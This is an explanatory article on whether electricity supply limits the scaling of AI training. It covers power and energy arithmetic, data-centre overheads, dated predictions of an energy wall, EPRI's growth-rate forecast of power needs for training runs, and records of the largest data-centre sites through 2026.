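# Electricity as a limit on AI scaling, and the case for energy-efficient training algorithms

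## Power, energy and computation in AI training

Training an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model takes a great deal of electricity, and the largest models have needed more each year. Since 2024, executives, analysts and forecasters have argued that the power supply cannot keep up with this growing demand, so progress in AI will stall unless developers find training algorithms that use less electricity.

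### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time. A 1 MW load that runs for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. A thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a thousand GWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Chip designers also measure energy in joules, and a joule is one watt for one second.

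Power and energy can move in opposite directions. In a test reported in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), engineers trained an image classifier on a single server and raised the number of images in each training step from 512 to 4,096. Average power rose by 1 kilowatt (kW), but total energy fell to a quarter of its previous level because training finished much sooner.

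A power plant or a grid connection limits power. A site with a 50 MW connection cannot draw 100 MW, however little it drew last month. Announcements of new data centres usually give capacity, the most that a site can draw, and average use is well below it. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put average use at around half of grid-connection capacity, but note that good records are scarce.

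### From computation to electricity

An AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model data in small pieces called tokens (for text, a token is a word or part of one), compares the model's predictions with the data, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

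For most language models, that total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes two of the six to the forward pass, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and about four to the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

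Specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. No training run reaches this peak, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and whole clusters sit idle when a part fails. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the research institute Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives 30–40% as typical of large runs.

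Some recent utilisation figures are lower. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an unusually full account of a real training run by an American developer, gives an average of 18% for the main training stage. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) also found about 18% in production jobs on 1,536 chips. It traced some higher readings to faulty software that had overstated the FLOP count, in one case threefold, so published utilisation figures deserve some caution. A low percentage also does not always mean slow chips. Beam's developers measured against a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and 18% of that is slightly more than an H100 delivers at 40%.

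When some of a chip's arithmetic units sit idle, its power draw does not fall in proportion. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that utilisation can be expected to track power only while arithmetic is the bottleneck. When moving data is the bottleneck, utilisation drops but the chip stays busy. Even an idle server draws about 20% of its rated power, according to the figure Smith and colleagues use. Raising utilisation therefore tends to lower the energy used per FLOP.

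AI chips account for less than half of the power a data centre draws at full load. Epoch AI breaks down the rest for systems built on Nvidia's GB200. Other processors, memory and connections inside the server bring the total to 1.53 times the power of the AI chips alone. Network switches and management computers multiply that by 1.14, which gives IT power, the draw of all the computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply IT power by 1.4, which brings the total, called facility power, to 2.44 times the power of the AI chips.

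Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total electricity use to that of its IT equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate a PUE of about 1.14 for American facilities that serve AI, while Epoch AI uses 1.4. Much of the gap arises because 1.4 applies at peak operation, while 1.14 is the ratio of energy over a whole year. The peak ratio matters for sizing a grid connection and the annual one for estimating consumption. Headline power figures may refer to either IT or facility power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* ranks record data centres by IT power, and a site with 1 GW of IT power could need up to 1.4 GW from its suppliers.

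Manufacturers' ratings overstate real power use. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) combined measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data and found that servers with eight H100 chips averaged at most 76% of their 10.2 kW rating, or 0.97 kW per chip, even under heavy training loads. With 14% added for networking and a PUE between 1.14 and 1.4, the facility draws 1.3 to 1.5 kW per chip. EPRI reaches a similar figure of 1.5 kW by dividing the 150 MW capacity of a cluster by its 100,000 H100s.

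### Training, experiments and inference

AI developers use electricity for training runs, experiments and inference. A training run produces one model in one continuous effort. The experiments that come before it consist of small trial runs, tests of new methods, the generation of artificial training data, and the training of models that are never released. In inference, a finished model answers requests or carries out tasks.

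Public discussion tends to concentrate on the final training run, which is a minor part of development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The estimates have wide error bars, and they are shares of spending, not FLOP. Spending may be a better guide than FLOP to electricity use, because it depends on the hours for which a company rents its chips, and chips draw power even while waiting for the next experiment.

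The share of power that goes to inference is less certain. Epoch AI wrote in August 2025 that AI power was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Smith and colleagues, using information from the market analysts Omdia, assume that training used about 35% of the power of AI servers in 2024 and will use about 20% in 2030, with inference using the rest. The categories do not match, because the Berkeley model does not count experiments separately, and neither split is based on metered data. A single act of inference uses little energy. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The total is large because around a billion people use such systems every week, and because AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves,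 use far more energy per request.

Training and inference are also no longer clearly separate. After learning from existing data (pretraining), a current model usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Generating these attempts is inference. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, then ran its main reinforcement-learning stage on about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, which took roughly twice as many chip-days. During that stage, about four in five chips generated attempts while the rest updated the model. Counting only pretraining would therefore leave out most of the electricity used to train Beam.

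### Why developers keep adding computation

Developers accept these costs because models trained with more computation have fairly consistently turned out better. Researchers describe this pattern with "scaling laws", in which a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model and its training data together. EPRI notes that the relationship has stayed stable over many orders of magnitude. The curve is close to a power law, so each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount. Steady progress through scaling alone therefore requires exponential growth in training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year.

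Scaling laws are observations that may not continue to hold, and a lower prediction error does not translate directly into useful skill. But Reflection AI recently found that Beam's scores kept rising as it put more computation into reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. Newkirk and colleagues observe that developers have so far consistently reinvested efficiency improvements in larger models that need more computation.

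### The power identity

Four quantities tie training compute to electricity:

**average power = training compute ÷ (run duration × FLOP per joule at facility level)**

The last term is the useful arithmetic that the whole data centre performs per joule it draws. It combines the chip's peak speed, its utilisation, and the power drawn per chip, including all overhead. The relation holds by definition, so any dispute is about the numbers that go into it.

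A hypothetical training run uses 10^26 FLOP, which Ostrovsky gives as the rough scale of recent leading models, and lasts 100 days. Its chips are similar to H100s. Each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, reaches 35% utilisation and draws 1.4 kW, including overhead.

- A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must perform about 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP every second.
- Each chip delivers 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run needs about 33,000 chips.
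- At 1.4 kW each, they draw about 46 MW.
- Over 2,400 hours, 46 MW amounts to about 111 GWh, roughly what 10,500 American homes use in a year.

In the identity's terms, 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 1,400 watts is 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The result is sensitive to utilisation. At 20% utilisation and the same draw per chip, the run would need 58,000 chips, 81 MW and 194 GWh. The estimate also leaves out the experiments. If energy use followed the spending proportions that Denain and Wu found, developing the model would take 0.5 to 1.2 TWh in all.

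For Reflection AI's Beam, the estimated productive pretraining time is within about a tenth of the recorded time. The model's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens imply 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, which 6,144 chips at 18% utilisation should finish in 15.5 days of productive work. Reflection AI recorded 77% of 21.9 days as productive, or 16.9 days. The other five days went to failures, restarts, repeated work and other uses of the cluster, during which much of the equipment would still have drawn power. The company published no electricity figure, but Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44 and an assumed rating of 1.0 to 1.4 kW per chip imply that pretraining drew at most 15 to 21 MW and used at most 8 to 11 GWh.

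The identity also shows every way to train with less power. Each change below halves the example's 46 MW if everything else stays the same.

| Change | Chips | Average power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | 46 MW | 111 GWh |
| Half the training compute | 16,500 | 23 MW | 56 GWh |
| Twice the duration (200 days) | 16,500 | 23 MW | 111 GWh |
| Twice the peak speed per chip, at the same draw | 16,500 | 23 MW | 56 GWh |
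| Twice the utilisation (70%), at the same draw | 16,500 | 23 MW | 56 GWh |
| Half the draw per chip (0.7 kW) | 33,000 | 23 MW | 56 GWh |

A longer run needs less power and fewer chips, but it saves no energy and delays the model relative to competitors. EPRI cites an estimate that no run should last beyond 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later, with better chips and methods, would finish at the same time with a better model. Faster chips are a dependable source of savings, with efficiency gains of 26–40% a year, though developers have to buy the new chips to get them. A utilisation of 70% is far higher than in any of the runs described here. Halving the draw per chip to 0.7 kW is harder still, because an H100 running at its rated power would use all of that itself, leaving none for the servers, network and cooling. Better cooling alone can save perhaps a tenth to a fifth.

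A training algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the FLOP needs half the chips, power and energy. Most people who call for better training methods mean this gain in algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm can also save electricity without saving any FLOP, for instance by keeping chips busier or by using less precise numbers, which take less energy to process.

All of these savings depend on the developer still wanting the same model. EPRI warns that the terms are not independent, because a large gain in hardware efficiency could lead to faster growth in training compute instead of lower power demand, particularly where power is scarce. A developer with a 46 MW site and chips that are twice as efficient can train the old model on 23 MW or use the full 46 MW for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

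## Predictions that AI will reach an energy limit within two years

AI reaches an energy limit when developers would use more computation if they could get the electricity. People who have predicted such a limit, often a year or two ahead, have meant different things by it.

### The dated predictions

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI developer xAI, has given the most dates for when AI will reach an energy limit. At an industry conference in early 2024, he described shortages first of chips, then of the transformers that lower the grid's voltage to a level computers can use, and then of electricity. New Atlas' *Elon Musk* quotes his forecast that in 2025 companies "just can't find enough electricity to run all the chips".

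Musk was less specific that April in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He described chips as the big constraint so far and expected electricity supply to become crucial in the next year or two, according to a Reuters story in BusinessLIVE (2024). He also gave figures of about 20,000 H100 chips for training xAI's Grok 2 model and 100,000 for training Grok 3. At EPRI's figure of 1.5 kW per chip, those would draw 30 MW and 150 MW, respectively.

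In May 2025, Elon Musk told CNBC that AI data centres could face power problems in mid to late 2026, according to investingLive's *Musk says AI could run into power capacity issues* (2025). He was then planning a gigawatt-size site near Memphis, which he expected to complete in six to nine months, according to Newsio's copy of CNBC's report, *Elon Musk says AI could run into power capacity issues* (2025).

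Musk made his best-known version of this prediction in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. He argued that chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply grew by a few per cent a year, so that very soon, perhaps later that year, "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on". According to the Forum's transcript, he made an exception for China, where electricity supply is growing fast.

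Musk narrowed the claim two weeks later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. He guessed that, towards the end of 2026, chips meant for large clusters would start "piling up" without power. Chips in cars and robots would not be affected, because cars and robots can charge at night, when the grid has spare capacity. Musk was also arguing for data centres in orbit, which SpaceX would launch, so he had a commercial interest in the claim that power on Earth was running out.

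Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, was more cautious. In April 2024, in Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he said that the chip shortage was easing and that energy would constrain developers before they ran out of reasons to invest. He thought Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Many data centres then drew 50 to 100 MW, and a big one perhaps 150 MW. Nobody had yet built a 1 GW data centre. Zuckerberg thought somebody would, but said "it's not going to be next year".

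In the same year a forecaster gave a 33% chance that such a gap would significantly slow growth in the number of chips per leading training run straight after GPT-5. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had needed roughly 15 to 25 MW. If GPT-5 used ten times as many chips, it would need about 250 MW, and another tenfold step would take up to 2.5 GW. No site could supply that much, and building one that could would take years. The forecaster cut the estimate to 15% after readers pointed out that Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, so a run did not have to fit into one.

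Even this forecast predicted slower growth rather than a halt. If the larger site took four years to build, the number of chips per run would grow about 1.8-fold a year. With assumed gains of 1.3-fold a year from better chips and 1.7-fold from better algorithms, the forecaster expected effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) to grow fourfold a year. The forecaster's estimates of the earlier rate ranged from about sixfold to 22-fold a year.

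The research firm Gartner (2024) predicted in November 2024 that power availability would leave 40% of existing AI data centres "operationally constrained" by 2027. It expected shortages to limit the growth of new data centres from 2026 and the price of power to rise. It reasoned that the additional AI servers would need 500 TWh a year by 2027, 2.6 times the 2023 level, and that utilities could not expand fast enough to provide it. Collins (2026), in *AI servers set to out-consume every traditional data center by 2027*, reported a later Gartner forecast that power consumption would exceed capacity by 2030.

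More recent warnings tend to look further ahead. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030, and notes that another five years at the same growth rate would bring them to 500 GW. Horton, a former British government energy official, sees three possible futures. AI companies may invest in energy infrastructure now and keep growing smoothly, America may decide that training more capable models is not a priority, or the growth of American models may slow without anyone deciding that it should.

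### Four claims about an energy limit

These predictions mix four claims, which call for different evidence.

The mildest prediction is that power will cost more or arrive later than developers want. Gartner's forecasts about prices and new sites are examples. This prediction would be confirmed if finished buildings repeatedly had to wait for grid connections, turbines or transformers, or if data-centre operators paid sharply more for a reliable supply. It would be refuted if large sites opened on schedule at steady electricity prices. Growth could still be very fast even if the prediction is correct, since a project that slips from 2026 to 2027 still adds its full capacity.

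Zuckerberg and the 2024 forecaster were mainly concerned with a site limit, meaning that no single location can supply enough power for the largest training run. It would be evidence for this limit if a developer shrank a planned run, or split it between locations, because its largest site had too little power. A working site with more power than the largest run needs would refute it. Splitting a run may have few drawbacks, so the site limit could be real but hardly slow developers down.

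Musk's distinctive claim is that chips will sit idle for lack of power. It would be confirmed if a lack of power kept large numbers of delivered chips switched off for months, well beyond the normal time for installation and testing. It would be false if operators switched chips on about as fast as manufacturers shipped them. Empty buildings are weaker evidence, because they show a delay but not unused chips. Fortune reported in January 2026 that two large data centres in Santa Clara, California, might sit empty for years while they waited for electricity. Gartner's 40% is hard to interpret because Gartner did not define "operationally constrained" in its announcement. The term could cover both a site that runs at 95% of capacity on hot afternoons and a site that leaves half its chips off.

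The strongest claim is that AI capability will stop improving. A run of disappointing models would not be enough to confirm it, because a shortage of data or a failure of the scaling laws could produce the same result. Developers with ample power would also have to keep improving their models while those without it stalled. If leading models kept improving across a broad range of tasks, the claim would be false, however many data centres were waiting for grid connections.

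Headlines often exaggerate mild claims. Tom's Hardware reported Zuckerberg's remarks about permits and large clusters under the headline *AI GPU bottleneck has eased, but now power will constrain AI growth*. Amir (2026), in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*, presented Gartner's forecast for 2030 as a possible halt. In October 2026 Axios announced that the AI race was hitting an "energy wall". The underlying report was from the bank Goldman Sachs, whose head of digital infrastructure banking called power "probably the forever bottleneck". Yet the consequences listed in Mills (2026), *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, were a longer and less predictable build-out, delayed returns and greater risk for investors.

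The table sorts the dated predictions by the claim each one makes.

| Prediction | Deadline | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, early 2024 | 2025 | Idle chips |
| Musk, April 2024 | Within one or two years | Electricity becomes crucial, in no stated sense |
| Zuckerberg, April 2024 | No 1 GW data centre in 2025 | Site limit, caused by delay |
| Forecaster, 2024 | Straight after GPT-5 | Site limit, leading to slower growth in chips per run |
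| Gartner, November 2024 | 2026 for new sites, 2027 for existing ones | Delay and higher cost, perhaps some idle chips |
| Musk, May 2025 | Middle to end of 2026 | Power problems, in no stated sense |
| Musk, January and February 2026 | Perhaps by the end of 2026 | Idle chips in large clusters outside China |

None of these predictions amounts to a claim that capability will stop improving.

### Testing for a binding constraint

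People who call power "the bottleneck" usually mean that it is the binding constraint. An input is the binding constraint when a little more of it would raise output now, but more of the other inputs would not.

Two hypothetical firms, Northfield and Southgate, use equipment with the figures from the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Northfield has 33,000 chips in a finished building with no grid connection, while Southgate has a 46 MW connection and an empty building, so neither can train anything. An extra megawatt would let Northfield run about 700 of its chips, at 1.4 kW each, but another thousand chips would sit unused. Southgate already has unused power, so an extra megawatt would not help it, but each new chip would add 3.5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Northfield is limited by power and Southgate by chips, so only Northfield has reached an energy limit.

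If Northfield moved its chips into Southgate's building, the two firms would have enough chips and powered space to complete the run in 100 days. Idle chips at one company therefore do not prove that the whole industry is short of power. The industry would be short only if more chips were waiting for electricity than all the spare powered space elsewhere could hold.

Real companies have some of each input. Suppose Northfield gets a 23 MW connection, which is enough to run half its chips, so the same training run takes 200 days. Power is still the binding constraint, because every additional megawatt would speed up training, but the firm gets its model about three months late instead of never. A binding constraint limits the pace of production without stopping it, and production can accelerate as the scarce input grows.

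A power shortage can also limit a company's computing capacity when no chips sit idle. A company that expects to wait two years for a connection will probably delay its chip order, so it will have no unused chips. Musk's prediction that chips will pile up could then fail even though he was right about the power shortage. A better test than counting idle chips is whether the company would buy and install more if a utility offered it another 10 MW tomorrow.

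The main limit on AI scaling depends on the time period. Patel asked Zuckerberg whether a company with a trillion dollars could solve the energy problem by spending, and Zuckerberg replied that the obstacle was time, because new power plants and transmission lines need permits and take years to build. Northfield may be unable to get its connection within a few months, however much it spends. Over five or ten years, it could pay for a power plant, and money might become the main limit. Musk told Patel that power would be the limiting factor until companies could put data centres in space, and that chips would be afterwards.

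### The argument in full

Most of these predictions cover only part of the case for energy-efficient training, but an early essay, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, connects more of its steps. An AI winter is a period in which progress, funding and interest decline. Written around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, the essay estimates that training the model would have cost $5 million at market prices, including $350,000 (7%) for electricity. Once chips can no longer become much more efficient, which the essay put about 20 years away, the cost of electricity would limit how far the price of computation could fall. Developers would then need better algorithms, and progress would slow if they could not find them quickly enough.

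Today's version of the argument replaces the cost of energy with its availability and shortens 20 years to one or two. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. AI capability will keep improving at its recent pace only if developers keep using much more physical computation.
2. Chips are becoming more efficient too slowly to offset that growth, so AI will need much more power.
3. Within one or two years, AI's demand for power will outgrow what suppliers can deliver.
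4. Developers cannot get around the shortage by generating their own power, splitting runs between sites, training for longer or building in other countries.
5. Power will run short before chips, memory or money do.
6. Growth in computation will therefore slow to the pace at which new power arrives.
7. Progress in AI will therefore slow or stop, unless developers find training algorithms that use less energy.

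The first five statements are premises and the last two are conclusions. Musk's comparison of chip production with electricity supply supports the claims that demand will outgrow supply and that power will run short before chips. A conclusion about AI capability also depends on the first premise, which speakers rarely state. Horton comes close to stating it when she writes that companies wanting increasingly capable AI into the 2030s must invest much more in energy infrastructure now.

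*But won't we run out of data*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, disputes the premise. It argues that general intelligence does not inherently need a power station, since a human runs on about 100 watts. According to the same page, the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware improves by 40% a year. The page also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. If both trends continued, a developer that kept replacing its chips could increase its effective compute almost fourfold a year on a fixed supply of power.

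The human comparison shows that such efficiency is possible, but not when engineers will achieve it. Past gains from algorithms may also be a poor guide to progress once computation stops growing, because researchers find and test better methods by running experiments. A power shortage could therefore slow the discovery of the algorithms needed to make up for it. The first premise is hard to dismiss outright, but it needs its own evidence.

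If computation grows only as fast as the power supply and chip efficiency allow, AI progress may slow but need not stop. It would stop only if the gains from more efficient chips, better algorithms and additional power all ran out or became too small to matter.

There are also possible remedies other than a new training algorithm. At the start of 2025, the chief executive of SambaNova, a chip company, warned in the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* that power demand could exceed supply within two to three years, and concluded that AI had to become more efficient. The proposed solutions were ready-made open models, software that makes better use of existing hardware, and more efficient chips, which SambaNova sells. If inference uses most of the electricity, as Smith and colleagues assume, savings in inference could free more power than savings in training.

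The first premise is also in some tension with the remedy, because it depends on better algorithms not making up for missing computation, while the remedy depends on developers finding algorithms that do. Both can be true if developers have neglected efficiency because adding computation was easier. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, the GPT-3-era essay, openly assumes this, stating that doubling the computation is often a better choice than working on the algorithm. A power shortage would change that choice, and how much it slowed progress would depend on how quickly researchers could find savings they previously had little reason to seek.

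## How much power the largest training runs need

AI will need much more power if developers add computation faster than chips become more efficient. In August 2025, EPRI published the most detailed public forecast of how much power a single training run will need. The largest runs at the time drew 100 to 150 MW, and EPRI expected them to reach 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky.

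### Dividing out the growth rates

EPRI's method is the power identity rewritten in terms of yearly growth:

**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in hardware energy efficiency × growth in run duration)**

Power here means peak facility power, so a run's average draw is somewhat lower.

Since 2018, the training compute of the largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9). xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times as much as GPT-4 two years earlier.

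The estimated growth rate of hardware energy efficiency depends on which chips are in the sample. Nine widely used AI chips released since 2019 show a gain of 40% a year, while a set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 shows 26%. The larger set gives a more statistically reliable estimate, but the smaller one is closer to what AI developers buy. Nvidia's B200 performs 62% more FLOP per joule than the H100, which came out two years earlier, equivalent to a gain of 27% a year.

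Training runs have also become longer, by 26% a year since 2010 among notable models and by about 50% a year since 2018 among the largest. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train, and Grok 3 perhaps 120. The longest run EPRI found among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, at 180 days.

With rounded figures, power grows 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27-fold a year. EPRI also estimated the power of past runs directly from the hardware that developers disclosed, and found that it grew 2.2-fold a year. The two results are close, though they come from somewhat different sets of models.

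For the years to 2030, EPRI kept the growth in training compute at 4.2-fold and changed the other two inputs. It expected duration to grow by only 10–20% a year, because a 100-day run that lengthened by 26% a year would last 400 days after six years, close to the point at which starting later with better chips would be the better choice. It assumed efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year. The lower figure is the average of the two historical rates. The higher figure also assumes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which could double the FLOP per joule over five years.

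| Case | Compute | Efficiency | Duration | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, all notable models' durations | 4.0× | 1.40× | 1.26× | 2.3× |
| Past, largest models' durations | 4.2× | 1.33× | 1.50× | 2.1× |
| Forecast, fast gains in efficiency and duration | 4.2× | 1.52× | 1.20× | 2.3× |
| Forecast, slow gains in efficiency and duration | 4.2× | 1.33× | 1.10× | 2.9× |

EPRI then ran a simulation that drew all three growth rates at random from their ranges. In the median result, power grew 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of results fell between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold.

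EPRI's trend line starts at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years later, power would reach 4.1 GW with 2.2-fold annual growth, 9.5 GW at the median rate, and 16.4 GW with 2.9-fold annual growth. EPRI fitted the line to several large runs, and Grok 3's cluster, at 150 MW, was already well above it. Starting from 150 MW would nearly double every figure in the forecast.

### Which input matters most

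Growth in training compute has the largest effect on the 2030 figure. Moving the growth rate from the bottom of its confidence interval to the top raises the result 4.7-fold after five years. Moving across the full range changes the result about twofold for efficiency and about 1.5-fold for duration. If compute grew threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold, with the other inputs in the middle of their ranges, the largest run in 2030 would need about 1.7 GW instead of 9 GW.

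EPRI's forecast is mostly higher than the historical trend because developers that can no longer lengthen their training runs need bigger clusters to keep compute growing at the same pace. They could also accept slower growth in compute, which Epoch AI calls the main uncertainty on the upper side of the forecast. For that reason, Epoch AI also shows a plain continuation of the 2.2-fold trend. A separate data set of AI supercomputers points to slightly slower growth, with power doubling every year. Epoch AI calculates that the largest supercomputer would still need 9 GW in 2030 at that rate, because this trend starts from a higher level. xAI's Memphis site already had 300 MW in mid-2025.

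Growth in training compute has been steady through several changes of method, including the arrival of language models, but EPRI says it must slow eventually, "almost certainly by the 2030s". One reason is the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If runs lengthen by 15% a year, 4.2-fold growth in training compute requires the largest cluster to become 3.7 times as fast each year. Because that is faster than the growth in chip sales, the largest run would need a growing share of the world's chips. The largest site held less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, so the share has room to grow, but it cannot grow forever. Epoch AI concludes in another article that the whole build-out of computing capacity would have to accelerate for scaling to continue,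 and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

EPRI did not model limits on electricity supply in detail. Its estimate of 4–16 GW is the power developers would want if the trends held, and it doubts that the upper end is achievable. It also held utilisation and cooling overhead constant because it lacked evidence that either would change much.

### The forecast against 2026 data

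On EPRI's trend, the largest training run at the end of 2026 should draw roughly 370 to 620 MW, but public records cannot show whether one does. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the largest run in Epoch AI's model database, and as of August 2026 the record was a little over 100 MW. *Power & grid demand* ranks models from the same database by training compute, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is first with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may be missing because many developers publish too little for anyone to estimate theirs. But newer models do not always take more computation. GPT-5 is listed at about a sixth of the training compute of the earlier GPT-4.5.

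Data centres are easier to measure than training runs, because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The power used by training runs has historically grown at nearly the same rate. The table gives the record at each date, including the new records Epoch AI expects by mid-2028.

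| Date | Site | Owner | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
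| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW |
| February 2027 (expected) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028 (expected) | Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 (expected) | New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (expected) | Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW |

The November figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's most recent ranking, in which OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. If the record had doubled every ten months from its June level, it would have reached about 1,370 MW by late November, so it is slightly behind the trend. Individual estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Earlier in November, it still listed Colossus 2 in second place, at 946 MW.

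The three sites due in 2028 have only about half the power expected from the trend. A line fitted to the later sites alone rises 1.5-fold a year, doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown because it is based on a handful of unfinished projects. If the slower rate did hold, training compute for runs confined to the largest site would grow more slowly than in the past. With chips improving by 40% a year and runs lengthening by 15%, it would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

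Construction has so far run months rather than years behind schedule. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. If facility power is about 1.3 times IT power, as is typical, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March, two months late, and Colossus 2 in June, four months late. Abilene has since passed it too. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, near Atlanta, were still at 0.8 to 0.9 GW in late November 2026. Zuckerberg correctly forecast in 2024 that nobody would have a 1 GW data centre in 2025; the largest site ended that year at about 0.8 GW.

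Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips are more efficient. Epoch AI found that by June 2026, the record for computing capacity at one site was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing that by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power shows that computing capacity per watt grew about 1.4-fold a year, the rate EPRI cites for leading AI chips. Capacity per watt can differ just as much between sites. Abilene has a fifth less IT power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity.

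A site's power limits the size of the run it can host, and few runs come near that limit. Assuming a ratio of 1.4, which is typical for companies other than the largest cloud operators, Colossus 2 now has about 1.7 GW of facility power, about three to five times what EPRI's trend implies for the largest run. Even a run that had grown from Grok 3's 150 MW at the fastest rate in the forecast would need only about 1.2 GW. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the coding company Cursor also use Colossus 2, so no single run is likely to get all of the site's power.

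EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run will need 1.2 to 3 GW by mid-2028, when Fairwater in Wisconsin should have 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power. One campus could therefore still host almost any run in the forecast, if its owner used the whole site for it. By 2030, even a run at the low end of the forecast would need a larger site than any in the table. If developers do reach a site limit, known construction plans suggest that they will reach it at the end of the decade.

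Developers also need far more power than their largest run draws, because final runs take only 10–23% of R&D compute spending. That share depends partly on what counts as a final run. MiniMax's share fell from 22.6% to 12.2% when Epoch AI left out the company's Hailuo video models. If a developer makes one 1 GW run of 100 days each year, and energy use is proportional to spending, those shares imply that its R&D would draw an average of 1.2 to 2.7 GW over the year, before any inference for customers. But experiments can run at other sites, so they raise the company's total demand without requiring a bigger campus.

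### Splitting a run between sites

The simplest way to train one model at several sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. At each training step, each site processes its own share of a batch of data and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change that parameter to reduce the model's error. The sites then combine their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

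This exchange, called synchronisation, happens at every step. It does not change the result of training, because the combined gradient is the same one a single site would have computed from the whole batch. But if synchronisation takes long compared with processing a batch, expensive chips sit idle and the run takes longer.

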